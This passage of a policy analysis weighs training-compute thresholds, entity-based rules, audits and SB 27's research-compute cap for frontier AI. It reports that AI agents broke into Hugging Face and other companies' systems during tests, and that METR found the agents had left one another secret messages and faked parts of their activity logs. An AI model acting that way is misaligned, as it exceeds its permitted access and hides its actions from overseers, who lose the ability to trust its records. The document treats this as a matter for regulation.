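- **writing 4 trillion tokens of practice problems:** 2 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23
- **reinforcement learning on 5 trillion tokens:** 8 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 4 × 10^24

The total is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The hardware formula gives nearly the same result for the pre-training stage. That stage would take 26 days, or 2.25 million seconds, on 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Multiplying these gives 10,000 × 2.25 million × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

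If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, it has to notify the Commission before pre-training starts and then meet the duties for systemic risk, unless it can rebut the presumption. The model crosses the EU's threshold only because the counting rule includes compute beyond pre-training, which alone would leave it 10% below.

The same model's training compute is about a seventh of California's threshold for a frontier model. SB 53 doesn't apply to the company, despite its revenue, if it has never trained or begun training a model above that threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3 model also falls between the two thresholds, at nearly four times the EU's and less than half of California's. Some of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 probably do too, since most of them took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

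### Washington's approach in 2026

The US federal government has no compute threshold in force. After Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the White House considered requiring a review of the most capable models before their release. CSIS reports that the executive order that followed in June only set up a voluntary framework, in which companies can give the government early access to their models.

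The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) to evaluate their models before release. Meta is among the five labs with the most compute, but it isn't on CSIS's list of these agreements, which runs to June 2026.

The government also used compulsion on 12 June, when it issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

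This approach has one advantage over a compute threshold because officials responded to what Mythos could do, which is much closer to the danger than the number of operations used to train it. But a developer can't know in advance whether its next model will prompt an order, and a company that declines to share its models early may escape attention until release. Blocking foreign users also does nothing to prevent an accident inside the lab. With a compute threshold, officials would at least know early which models to test.

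Congress may replace the state laws before anyone has much experience with them. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The override would last for three years after the act passed. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft's wording could cover all three state frontier laws. The sponsors hadn't formally introduced the draft by December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

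In July, the draft's sponsors also introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose tiers depend on a developer's revenue and spending on AI. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the Senate bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities and override state AI laws.

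If Congress passed the Great American AI Act as drafted, California, New York and Illinois could lose their thresholds until about 2030. American developers that sell their models in Europe would still have to count their FLOP, because the EU's rules apply wherever a developer is based.

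## What do training-compute thresholds miss, and where should the line sit?

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote in his veto message, quoted by KQED, that this could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 FLOP threshold, so his objection applies to that law too. Anthropic now wants a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but its critics say a low threshold would burden companies that pose little danger.

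### Four ways to stay below a threshold

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) described to build a highly capable model without crossing a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, add parameters to a trained model and train it further, or train a modest model and give it far more inference compute than usual.

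Fine-tuning, reuse and expansion all let a new model benefit from earlier compute. A law can partly deal with this by adding the earlier compute to the new model's total, as the EU's guidelines do when the new model incorporates an earlier model's parameters. This is harder when another company trained the earlier model and never published its compute. The EU also leaves out the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation.

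Training-compute thresholds also miss heavy inference, because it adds nothing to training compute however carefully a regulator counts. Ansari illustrates this with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts.

The extra inference can require little compute. Suppose the larger model has one trillion active parameters, and the smaller one has 17 billion and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Each token from the smaller model takes about a sixtieth of the compute, so it can make 100 attempts at a problem with less than twice the compute of one attempt by the larger model. This helps only if the smaller model sometimes succeeds and somebody can tell which attempt worked. In hacking, it is often possible to tell, so training-compute thresholds leave a serious gap for one of the dangers that most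 worry regulators.

Ansari compares the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and Britain's non-statutory code of practice, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. The comparison leaves out the American state laws, but their thresholds also count only training compute. SB 53 requires large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, but a model trained with less compute than the law's threshold stays outside the law however much compute it uses for inference.

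If lawmakers added inference compute to the training total, the combined figure would partly measure a model's popularity. Compute per task would be more informative, but a regulator can't know it before people start using the model.

Cloud companies and model providers could watch for suspicious use instead. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. That rating covers only whether the technology exists, and a second rater who checked seven of the 20 agreed on five. Ansari judges none of the 20 adequate against a capable state running its own models. Monitoring inference is harder than monitoring training because a provider must check huge numbers of small requests rather than a few customers with enormous jobs. Reading those requests also intrudes much more on users' privacy.

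### Training at several sites

Spreading a training run over several sites can make it harder for outsiders to notice, even though its FLOP count stays the same. For example, SB 1047's rule that cloud companies identify their customers would have applied only to clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more. A developer could use five sites with 20,000 H100s each, well below that limit. If the sites worked together without losing any time, they would still finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 29 days. Slow links between sites make this difficult today, though better training methods could reduce the delay.

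The laws that passed, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, depend even more on developers' honesty. CSIS notes that they place duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered compute providers.

### Why California received no report of the Hugging Face intrusion

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. KQED attributes this to the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing in August, lists the harms developers must report as death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion. Nobody has attributed any of these to the intrusion.

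According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the law also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but only outside an evaluation. This category comes closest to what happened, since METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, but they did so during a test. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

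Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gives a different explanation. He says the state's November 2026 review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, blames the 10^26 threshold. The word "threshold" may have caused confusion here, because it can refer to a model's size or an incident's severity. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that none of the frontier companies met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local takes her to mean severity, but she could also have meant compute.

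SB 53's incident rules apply only to frontier models, which the law defines as those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI's models were below that threshold, nothing they did could have been a reportable incident, however much harm they caused. But even if they were above it, the law would not have required a report, because the harm was too small and the agents were taking part in a test. The law's narrow definition of an incident is therefore enough to explain why California received no report, and lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would not have changed the outcome.

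State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, believes it would have covered the hack. But SB 1047 had the same 10^26 compute threshold as SB 53, plus a cost test, so he can be right only if OpenAI's models met that threshold. If they did, the compute threshold can't be why SB 53 failed.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which summarises the November review, recommends expanding incident reporting and setting baseline standards for all AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also calls for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents, but leaves open which companies to cover. A sensible reporting rule would cover any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, including access during a test. It would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion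 and the similar cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, if the models met the law's size threshold.

### How many models will a fixed threshold cover?

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will have crossed each threshold by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Estimated models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
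|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

They start from the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate averages the historical growth in training compute, 6.3-fold, with a more detailed forecast of 3.4-fold, which they give three times the weight. They assume that training released models takes 40% of the total compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of all training compute.

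The forecast depends on how concentrated frontier training is. If the largest run takes half of all training compute, at most two developers can do a run that large, and if it takes 5%, up to 20 can. Kumar and Manning let this share vary between 5% and 50% and give more weight to the lower values, because they expect more developers to reach the frontier. If the leading labs pull further ahead instead, fewer models will cross the thresholds.

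Models are hard to count for 2026 because most developers of closed models don't publish their training compute. If the totals had grown at a constant rate from the April 2025 counts towards the median forecasts, there would now be about 60 models above 10^25 and about 10 above 10^26. The number above 10^26 may be growing more slowly than this, since McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than that. But one lab's releases aren't enough to establish this, especially since Anthropic believes its training is unusually efficient.

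The number of models above a threshold differs from the number a regulator would have to supervise. Some models are available only in other countries, and the EU's rules may not cover image and video generators. Companies that modify a model could add to the total. Since each large lab releases several models a year, 165 models could come from a few dozen developers or fewer.

The choice between the two thresholds should also affect the regulator's workload less over time. In April 2025, the EU's threshold covered about 15 times as many models as California's. Under the median forecasts, it would cover only about twice as many by the end of 2028.

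### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 is meant for large developers. In October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his claim that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

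David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he objected that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. Rich labs could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small ones, so a law meant to restrain the leading labs could protect them from competition.

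Sacks is right that a fixed threshold gets easier to reach. Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million in 2024, excluding staff and experiments. If the compute a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the same run costs about $3.5 million now and will cost less than $2 million by the end of 2028, which many start-ups could afford.

He is also right that fixed costs favour large companies. If complying with a law cost $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million would spend 20%.

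However, these arguments are much weaker against a rule that applies only to large developers. A start-up could cross 10^25 FLOP and still be exempt if the law covered only companies with, say, at least $500 million in revenue. The dispute therefore depends largely on how the bill defines a large developer and whether growing start-ups would soon meet that definition. A regulator can check a company's revenue more easily than its training compute.

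Four days after Sacks's remarks, McCandlish disclosed that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is less than ten times Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25. This seems to weaken the claim that 10^25 is far below the frontier. A threshold near 10^27 would miss all of these models.

Both sides have financial interests, since Anthropic would gain if a law slowed its smaller rivals and venture capitalists make money from start-ups. The simplest charge of self-interest against Anthropic doesn't fit very well, because the lower threshold would cover many of its own models that the higher one misses. But a company can still benefit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Congress can guard against this by writing the exemption for small developers carefully, whatever Anthropic's motives are.

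### Which way should the threshold move?

The obvious way to keep a compute threshold from going out of date is to revise it regularly, but people who agree on regular revision can disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold.

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 because a particular danger begins there. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 a year, the legislature has to lower the threshold to between 1.3 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^25 within two years to keep covering models that pose that danger. If it instead wants to cover only the largest models, it has to raise the threshold. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute used for frontier models. At that pace, the threshold would rise to between 1.6 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27 in two years. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor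 of roughly 60 to 200.

A legislature has to decide what a training-compute threshold is for before it can tell an agency how to revise it. The purpose here is to find developers whose models may have new and dangerous abilities, which is a reason to raise the threshold as frontier training runs grow. But if efficient labs can match the most capable models with much less compute than their rivals, the threshold has to be set well below the compute used in the largest run.

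Revising the threshold once a year would probably be quick enough. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability by less than a factor of three a year, which is smaller than the tenfold gap between the EU's and California's thresholds. The bigger problem is who can change the threshold. The EU can raise or lower its threshold without a new law, but California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations. Under the vetoed SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, the dollar amounts would have risen with inflation every year, but the original compute figure would have stayed in force until an agency adopted a new one. A slow agency could have left it unchanged for years.

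### A threshold tied to the largest run

Lawmakers could avoid repeated revisions by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning examine a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan staffing much more easily around these numbers than around a total that keeps accelerating.

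But a relative threshold could miss efficient labs. If the largest run is about 10^27 FLOP, the figure in Sacks's criticism, a rule covering models within a factor of ten of it would start at 10^26. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below that threshold. Widening the range to a factor of 100 would bring the threshold back to 10^25 and cover many more models.

A relative threshold also makes one company's duties depend on what another company does. If the largest run were 10^26 FLOP and a rival trained a model at 10^27, a developer with a model at 5 × 10^25 would stop being covered, although its model would be just as dangerous as before. The developer also might not know how large its rivals' secret runs are. A regulator could fix both problems by collecting the figures in confidence, publishing a threshold once a year, and keeping models covered once they have crossed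 it.

### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests come closer than training-compute thresholds to measuring danger, and they don't penalise developers for using inefficient methods. They can also account for heavy inference, which training thresholds can't. A model that fails a hacking task on its first attempt may succeed within a hundred, so a law that relied on test results would have to specify the inference compute as well as the tasks, for example by setting how many attempts the model gets and how long it may reason.

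But tests come too late for a regulator to decide which developers need good security at the start of a training run. Testing is also expensive and, as the Hugging Face intrusion shows, can be dangerous, so the regulator still needs a cheap way to choose which models to test.

California is building some of the institutions that capability tests would need. According to the Governor's summary of two recently signed laws, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Singer and colleagues think the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluations. Replacing the compute threshold with tests would be risky before enough qualified testers exist.

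### Combining compute with company size

A combined trigger applies a rule only to developers that cross a compute threshold and meet another condition. SB 53's heavier duties work this way, with revenue as the second condition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold while the bill was under discussion to address opponents' concerns.

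SB 27, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, uses a lower compute threshold and a different measure of developer size. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to developers that have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research, including compute and staff pay, in the past 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also supports the bill but calls it much more aggressive than AB 1, a bill introduced the same day that would strengthen SB 53. A much milder law could use the same compute and spending thresholds.

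The table applies four possible triggers to five imaginary developers:

| Developer | 10^25 alone | 10^26 alone | 10^26 and $500 million revenue | 10^25 and $1 billion research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient large lab: 5 × 10^25 FLOP, $5 billion revenue, $4 billion research | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Less efficient large lab: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, same finances | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
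| New lab with rich investors: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $2 billion research | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Start-up: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $20 million revenue, $30 million research | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Small team adapting an open-weight model: 10^23 FLOP of its own, $5 million research | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The fourth trigger covers all three well-funded labs and leaves out the start-up, which answers much of Sacks's objection. If the law tests company size separately, the compute threshold doesn't have to protect small companies and can be low enough to cover efficient labs. If lawmakers have to choose a number now, 10^25 with a size condition looks better than 10^26 on its own.

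Research spending is probably a better size condition than revenue, because a lab can build a dangerous model before it has customers. But spending is easier to disguise, since a company has some freedom to decide which costs count as frontier research. A law would need to define frontier research, and to count spending by affiliates so that a developer couldn't stay under the threshold by dividing its research among several companies.

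Adding a size condition also has a drawback, because it can exempt companies with capable models. Z.ai's reported compute spending in the first half of 2025 was equivalent to about $380 million a year, so it would probably have fallen below the $1 billion limit. Yet in October 2026 its open-weight model GLM-5.3 was only six or seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The small team in the last row of the table could build on such a model with almost no compute of its own. To cover these cases, a combined trigger needs to be paired with a power like the European Commission's to add a model below the threshold based on evidence of its capabilities.

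## Should duties attach to the developer rather than to the model?

Compute is concentrated in companies, but most compute thresholds apply to one model at a time. A lab with a million H100s could train twenty models of 5 × 10^25 FLOP each in about a month without crossing the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53. The law's revenue test accounts for company size, but the duties it triggers mostly concern models above that threshold.

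In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose making the company the main target of regulation. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The law would cover the company's risky activities as a whole, including its security and its internal use of models. Because planned spending counts, a new lab with rich investors could fall under the law before it had trained anything. They offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration, and say a legislature could count spending on compute alone.

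### Why regulate the company?

Part of the argument is that training compute is getting harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether compute should count twice when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all of its inference might count as training. A lab might also use a large model to find a more efficient design and then train a small model with that design, and it isn't obvious whether the large model's compute should count toward the small model's total. Lawmakers could answer these questions, but two states might answer them differently and so cover different models with the same threshold.

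Some dangers also arise from combinations of models. Suppose a lab has a very capable agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Each might pass its own safety test, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge. Hundreds of small models working together might be dangerous even if each took little compute to train.

A lab can also fail to vet its staff or let a rival steal a secret training method. The theft of methods looks like a bigger problem now than in 2025. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Anthropic's McCandlish disclosed, someone who stole Anthropic's methods might need only a fairly modest cluster to train comparable models. A rule requiring labs to protect only their finished models would not cover the theft of methods.

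The Hugging Face intrusion also supports attaching duties to the developer, because the gap in OpenAI's monitoring and the missed alerts were failures of the organisation. Authority over the whole company would have covered those failures and the unreleased research model that did most of the damage, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI labs to banks. US law regulates many financial firms by size, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. The law regulates medicines product by product, because a drug already sold doesn't usually become more dangerous through its maker's later conduct. The bank comparison works well for a model that a lab runs on its own servers, where it can change the safeguards or add tools at any time. An open-weight model is more like a drug. After people download it, the developer's later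 conduct has little effect on their copies, so some checks on the model itself are still needed before release.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are also wary of regulating the uses of AI instead. They point to a Texas bill, under consideration until March 2025, that would have required impact assessments from companies using AI in decisions such as hiring. Its definition of a decision was so broad that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media. An employer also has little chance of noticing that a model learned during training to deceive people.

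### Reporting without defining a new model

A law that requires a report on every new model has to define "new model". Developers constantly fine-tune their models, combine them and connect them to tools, and a report on every small change would be useless. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in any model they are training, storing or running. Companies would also report before any major decision that could substantially increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm.

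Companies and regulators could still argue about which decisions are major, but a mistake would matter less. If a company wrongly decided that a change was minor, the regulator would still hear about important findings in the next regular report. Under a model threshold, the same kind of mistake could take the model outside the law.

A law that targets the company can be light or strict, and Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of options without endorsing any. A light law would impose duties to disclose information. A stricter one could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version they mention resembles the regulation of nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspections.

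Meta's and Google's models broke into other companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, an outside contractor. A company-wide rule would also have to hold developers responsible for contractors that handle their models. Otherwise, developers could avoid the rule by moving risky work outside the company.

### California's objection

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics and policy researchers for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". A small company can build an influential and risky model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown. A threshold based on employee count could treat even leading labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic as small, while one based on the size of the whole business could catch huge companies in other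 industries that are only trying out AI.

Bommasani and colleagues' warning conflicts with Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal less than it first appears, because it is about ordinary measures of business size that ignore how the AI industry works. Ball and Ramakrishnan would count only spending on general-purpose AI research, so a supermarket chain experimenting with a chatbot would be far below their threshold. Neither group wants training compute to be the only test.

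Events since mid-2025 have weakened the concern that leading labs would look too small for the law to cover, at least when the law counts money rather than staff. In 2025, Anthropic spent about four times Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion research spending threshold on research compute alone. All four companies that disclosed intrusions by their models in 2026 would almost certainly have exceeded that threshold.

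The DeepSeek objection has held up much better, since a $1 billion threshold would probably miss Z.ai despite the hacking ability of its GLM-5.3 model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous models behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the largest developers would still need special oversight because some risks will be worst at those companies.

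A lower spending threshold would cover some of these followers. AB 1, the California bill that would strengthen SB 53, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026). Z.ai and MiniMax would both have exceeded that amount in 2025, since Epoch AI's figures for part of the year imply annual spending of about $360 million and $190 million, respectively, on research compute alone. California might still struggle to enforce its law against a company in China. The bill also keeps a model threshold but lowers it to 10^25 FLOP, as Mowshowitz notes.

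In 2025, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to SB 53 to avoid overburdening small start-ups. Lawmakers later raised it to $500 million. AB 1 would return to $100 million but apply the threshold to a company's research spending instead of its revenue.

### Four triggers and three companies

A law could identify developers by revenue, research spending, total compute or the capability of their models. Three imaginary companies show how much the choice matters:

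- **A large online retailer** has $50 billion in revenue. It spends $50 million a year on a chatbot that is far behind the best models, and uses 150,000 H100-equivalents, mostly to recommend products.
- **A small company** has $20 million in revenue, spends $30 million a year on research and uses 2,000 H100-equivalents. Through distillation, it has built a model only six months behind the best.
- **A private lab** has no revenue because it keeps its model, one of the world's best, for internal research. It spends $3 billion a year on research and uses 150,000 H100-equivalents.

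| Trigger | Retailer | Small company | Private lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Total compute above 100,000 H100-equivalents | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Capability within a year of the best model | Missed | Covered | Covered only if testers can see the model |

A revenue test gives the wrong answer in all three cases. It would cover the private lab if the lab also sold an older model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so the test works tolerably well today. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, and a lab could avoid the test by delaying sales.

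Total compute is the trigger closest to the idea that concentration itself justifies oversight. It would count failed experiments, inference and training runs together, so a lab couldn't avoid it by training many smaller models. But the retailer and the private lab use the same number of chips for very different purposes. Counting only research compute would exempt the retailer, though the regulator would then have to keep checking how the chips were used. The law would also have to count the chips a company uses rather than those it owns, or it would mostly identify cloud providers.

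Only a trigger based on capability would cover the small company, but test results come too late to trigger rules about training. Bommasani and colleagues also note this drawback. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law triggered by dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them.

Research spending correctly classifies the retailer and the private lab, and a company knows its budget before the year begins. It misses the small company, as any measure of size would. A sensible law would therefore use research spending to choose which companies need continuous oversight, and capability tests to find dangerous models built by anyone else. The small company wouldn't need inspectors in its offices, but its model should be tested before it publishes the parameters.

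Companies might also try to avoid any of the financial tests. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that companies will restructure to avoid SB 53's revenue test or train models just below its compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat several companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few frontier developers. This is a good answer to the concern that labs will split into subsidiaries, but it is less convincing if a lab relabels its research costs.

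They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. The list of companies probably does change more slowly, but a fixed sum of money buys more capability every year. At historical rates, cheaper chips and better methods together mean that a dollar spent on training buys 7 to 16 times as much effective compute after two years. A developer that kept its spending just below $1 billion could eventually become very dangerous without triggering the rule.

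### Checking what companies say

Company-wide duties produce many claims that outsiders can't check by using a lab's products, such as whether its monitoring covers every test. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, Singer and colleagues explain that the law has companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, because companies have much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims about risks and about how well the practices work. The report treats which companies to cover as a choice California still has to make.

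Verification is the weaker half of this arrangement because SB 53 doesn't require audits. AB 1 would change that by placing evaluators chosen by the state inside large developers and requiring developers to assess catastrophic risk before using a frontier model internally. Newsom's November recommendations also call for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

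*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for such checks. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that perform no more than a year behind the best, and proposes auditing the companies that develop them. Brundage and colleagues chose capability because it is more closely related to risk than compute or spending are, though they concede those are easier to administer. A year is a wide margin at the current pace. If time horizons grow tenfold a year and the best model can manage 27-hour tasks, a model that can manage only 2.7-hour tasks is about a year behind.

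The plan focuses on closed-weight models because open-weight ones raise different problems of access and safeguards. It would therefore mostly leave out the small company in the example above if that company published its model's weights. The definition can also miss a specialised biological model that scores badly on general tests. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might need its own threshold.

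Auditors would look at a company's computing hardware, its software and how its managers make safety decisions, as well as its models. The plan describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading labs to reach soon, auditors get more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, since an audit can become misleading within days.

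Auditors need independence as well as access. If a lab chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues suggest studying arrangements in which insurers or a regulator-controlled fund would pay the auditor, but don't recommend a particular one. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits.

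These proposals also agree partly because their authors overlap. Ball, Ramakrishnan and Bommasani all contributed to the auditing paper, and Singer was a lead writer of both the California Report and *Trust but Verify*. The auditing paper notes that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

A shortage of qualified people may limit company-wide oversight more than the wording of the law does. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety employ only a few hundred people full-time. With 300 people, they could assign 60 to each of five labs, but only six to each of fifty companies. For the next few years, this is a strong practical reason to reserve the most intensive audits for the few developers with the largest research budgets.

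## Can a law limit how much compute a lab spends on AI research?

Current laws use compute to decide which developers must report, run tests or accept audits. California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit how much of its compute a large lab may use to build more capable AI. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* quotes the bill's sponsor, State Senator Josh Becker, as saying that AI's "capabilities are outpacing our ability to control it". The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also backs the bill.

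### What SB 27 would require

The bill applies to developers that have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it, describe two limits on these developers. The first caps the percentage of a developer's compute that can go to frontier research, including training runs, experiments and AI agents that do research. The second is a waiting period before a developer can use a new model to automate its own research.

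| Provision | Start date | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | 1 April 2027 | The percentage |
| Waiting period for new models | 1 April 2027 | Its length |
| Further limits set by the state | July 2027 | What they would be |
| Independent verification of reports | 1 October 2028 | |
| Daily fines of $1 million or a share of global revenue, whichever is greater | | The share |

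Developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among research, serving customers and reducing risk. The reports would describe what the developers' models can do and include surveys of staff on how much AI speeds up their work.

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could set a minimum share of compute for safety, or limit the pace of progress in other ways. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the compute caps every quarter.

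Lawmakers also have a blunter option, a temporary moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced the same day that includes one on self-improving AI.

### A lab under a 40% cap

Suppose a lab uses 1 million H100-equivalents, a little less than Anthropic's estimated total at the end of 2025, and spends 60% of them on research. A 40% cap would force the lab to move 200,000 H100-equivalents to serving customers, safety work or other uses. The 400,000 left for research could perform 10^26 operations in about a week at the rate per chip that Meta achieved with Llama 3. The cap would slow the lab's research without stopping it from training very large models.

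How much such a limit would slow research depends on σ, Whitfill and Wu's measure of how easily labour can replace compute. The table shows how much research effort the lab would lose, assuming equal weights on compute and labour. In the last column, AI supplies a hundred times today's research labour.

| σ | People do the research | AI does it on chips the cap counts | AI does it on chips the cap doesn't count |
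|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 33% | 3% |
| 1 | 18% | 33% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| Near 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

As long as people do the research, the dispute over bottlenecks hardly affects the result unless σ is close to zero. If AI agents do all the research and the cap counts their chips, the lab loses a third of both its labour and its compute for experiments, so its research effort falls by a third whatever σ is. The dispute matters most if the agents can run on chips that the cap doesn't count, for instance at another company. A lab whose agents could easily make up for missing experiments would then lose almost none of its research effort.

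Progress might slow by less than these percentages, because researchers partly get in each other's way.

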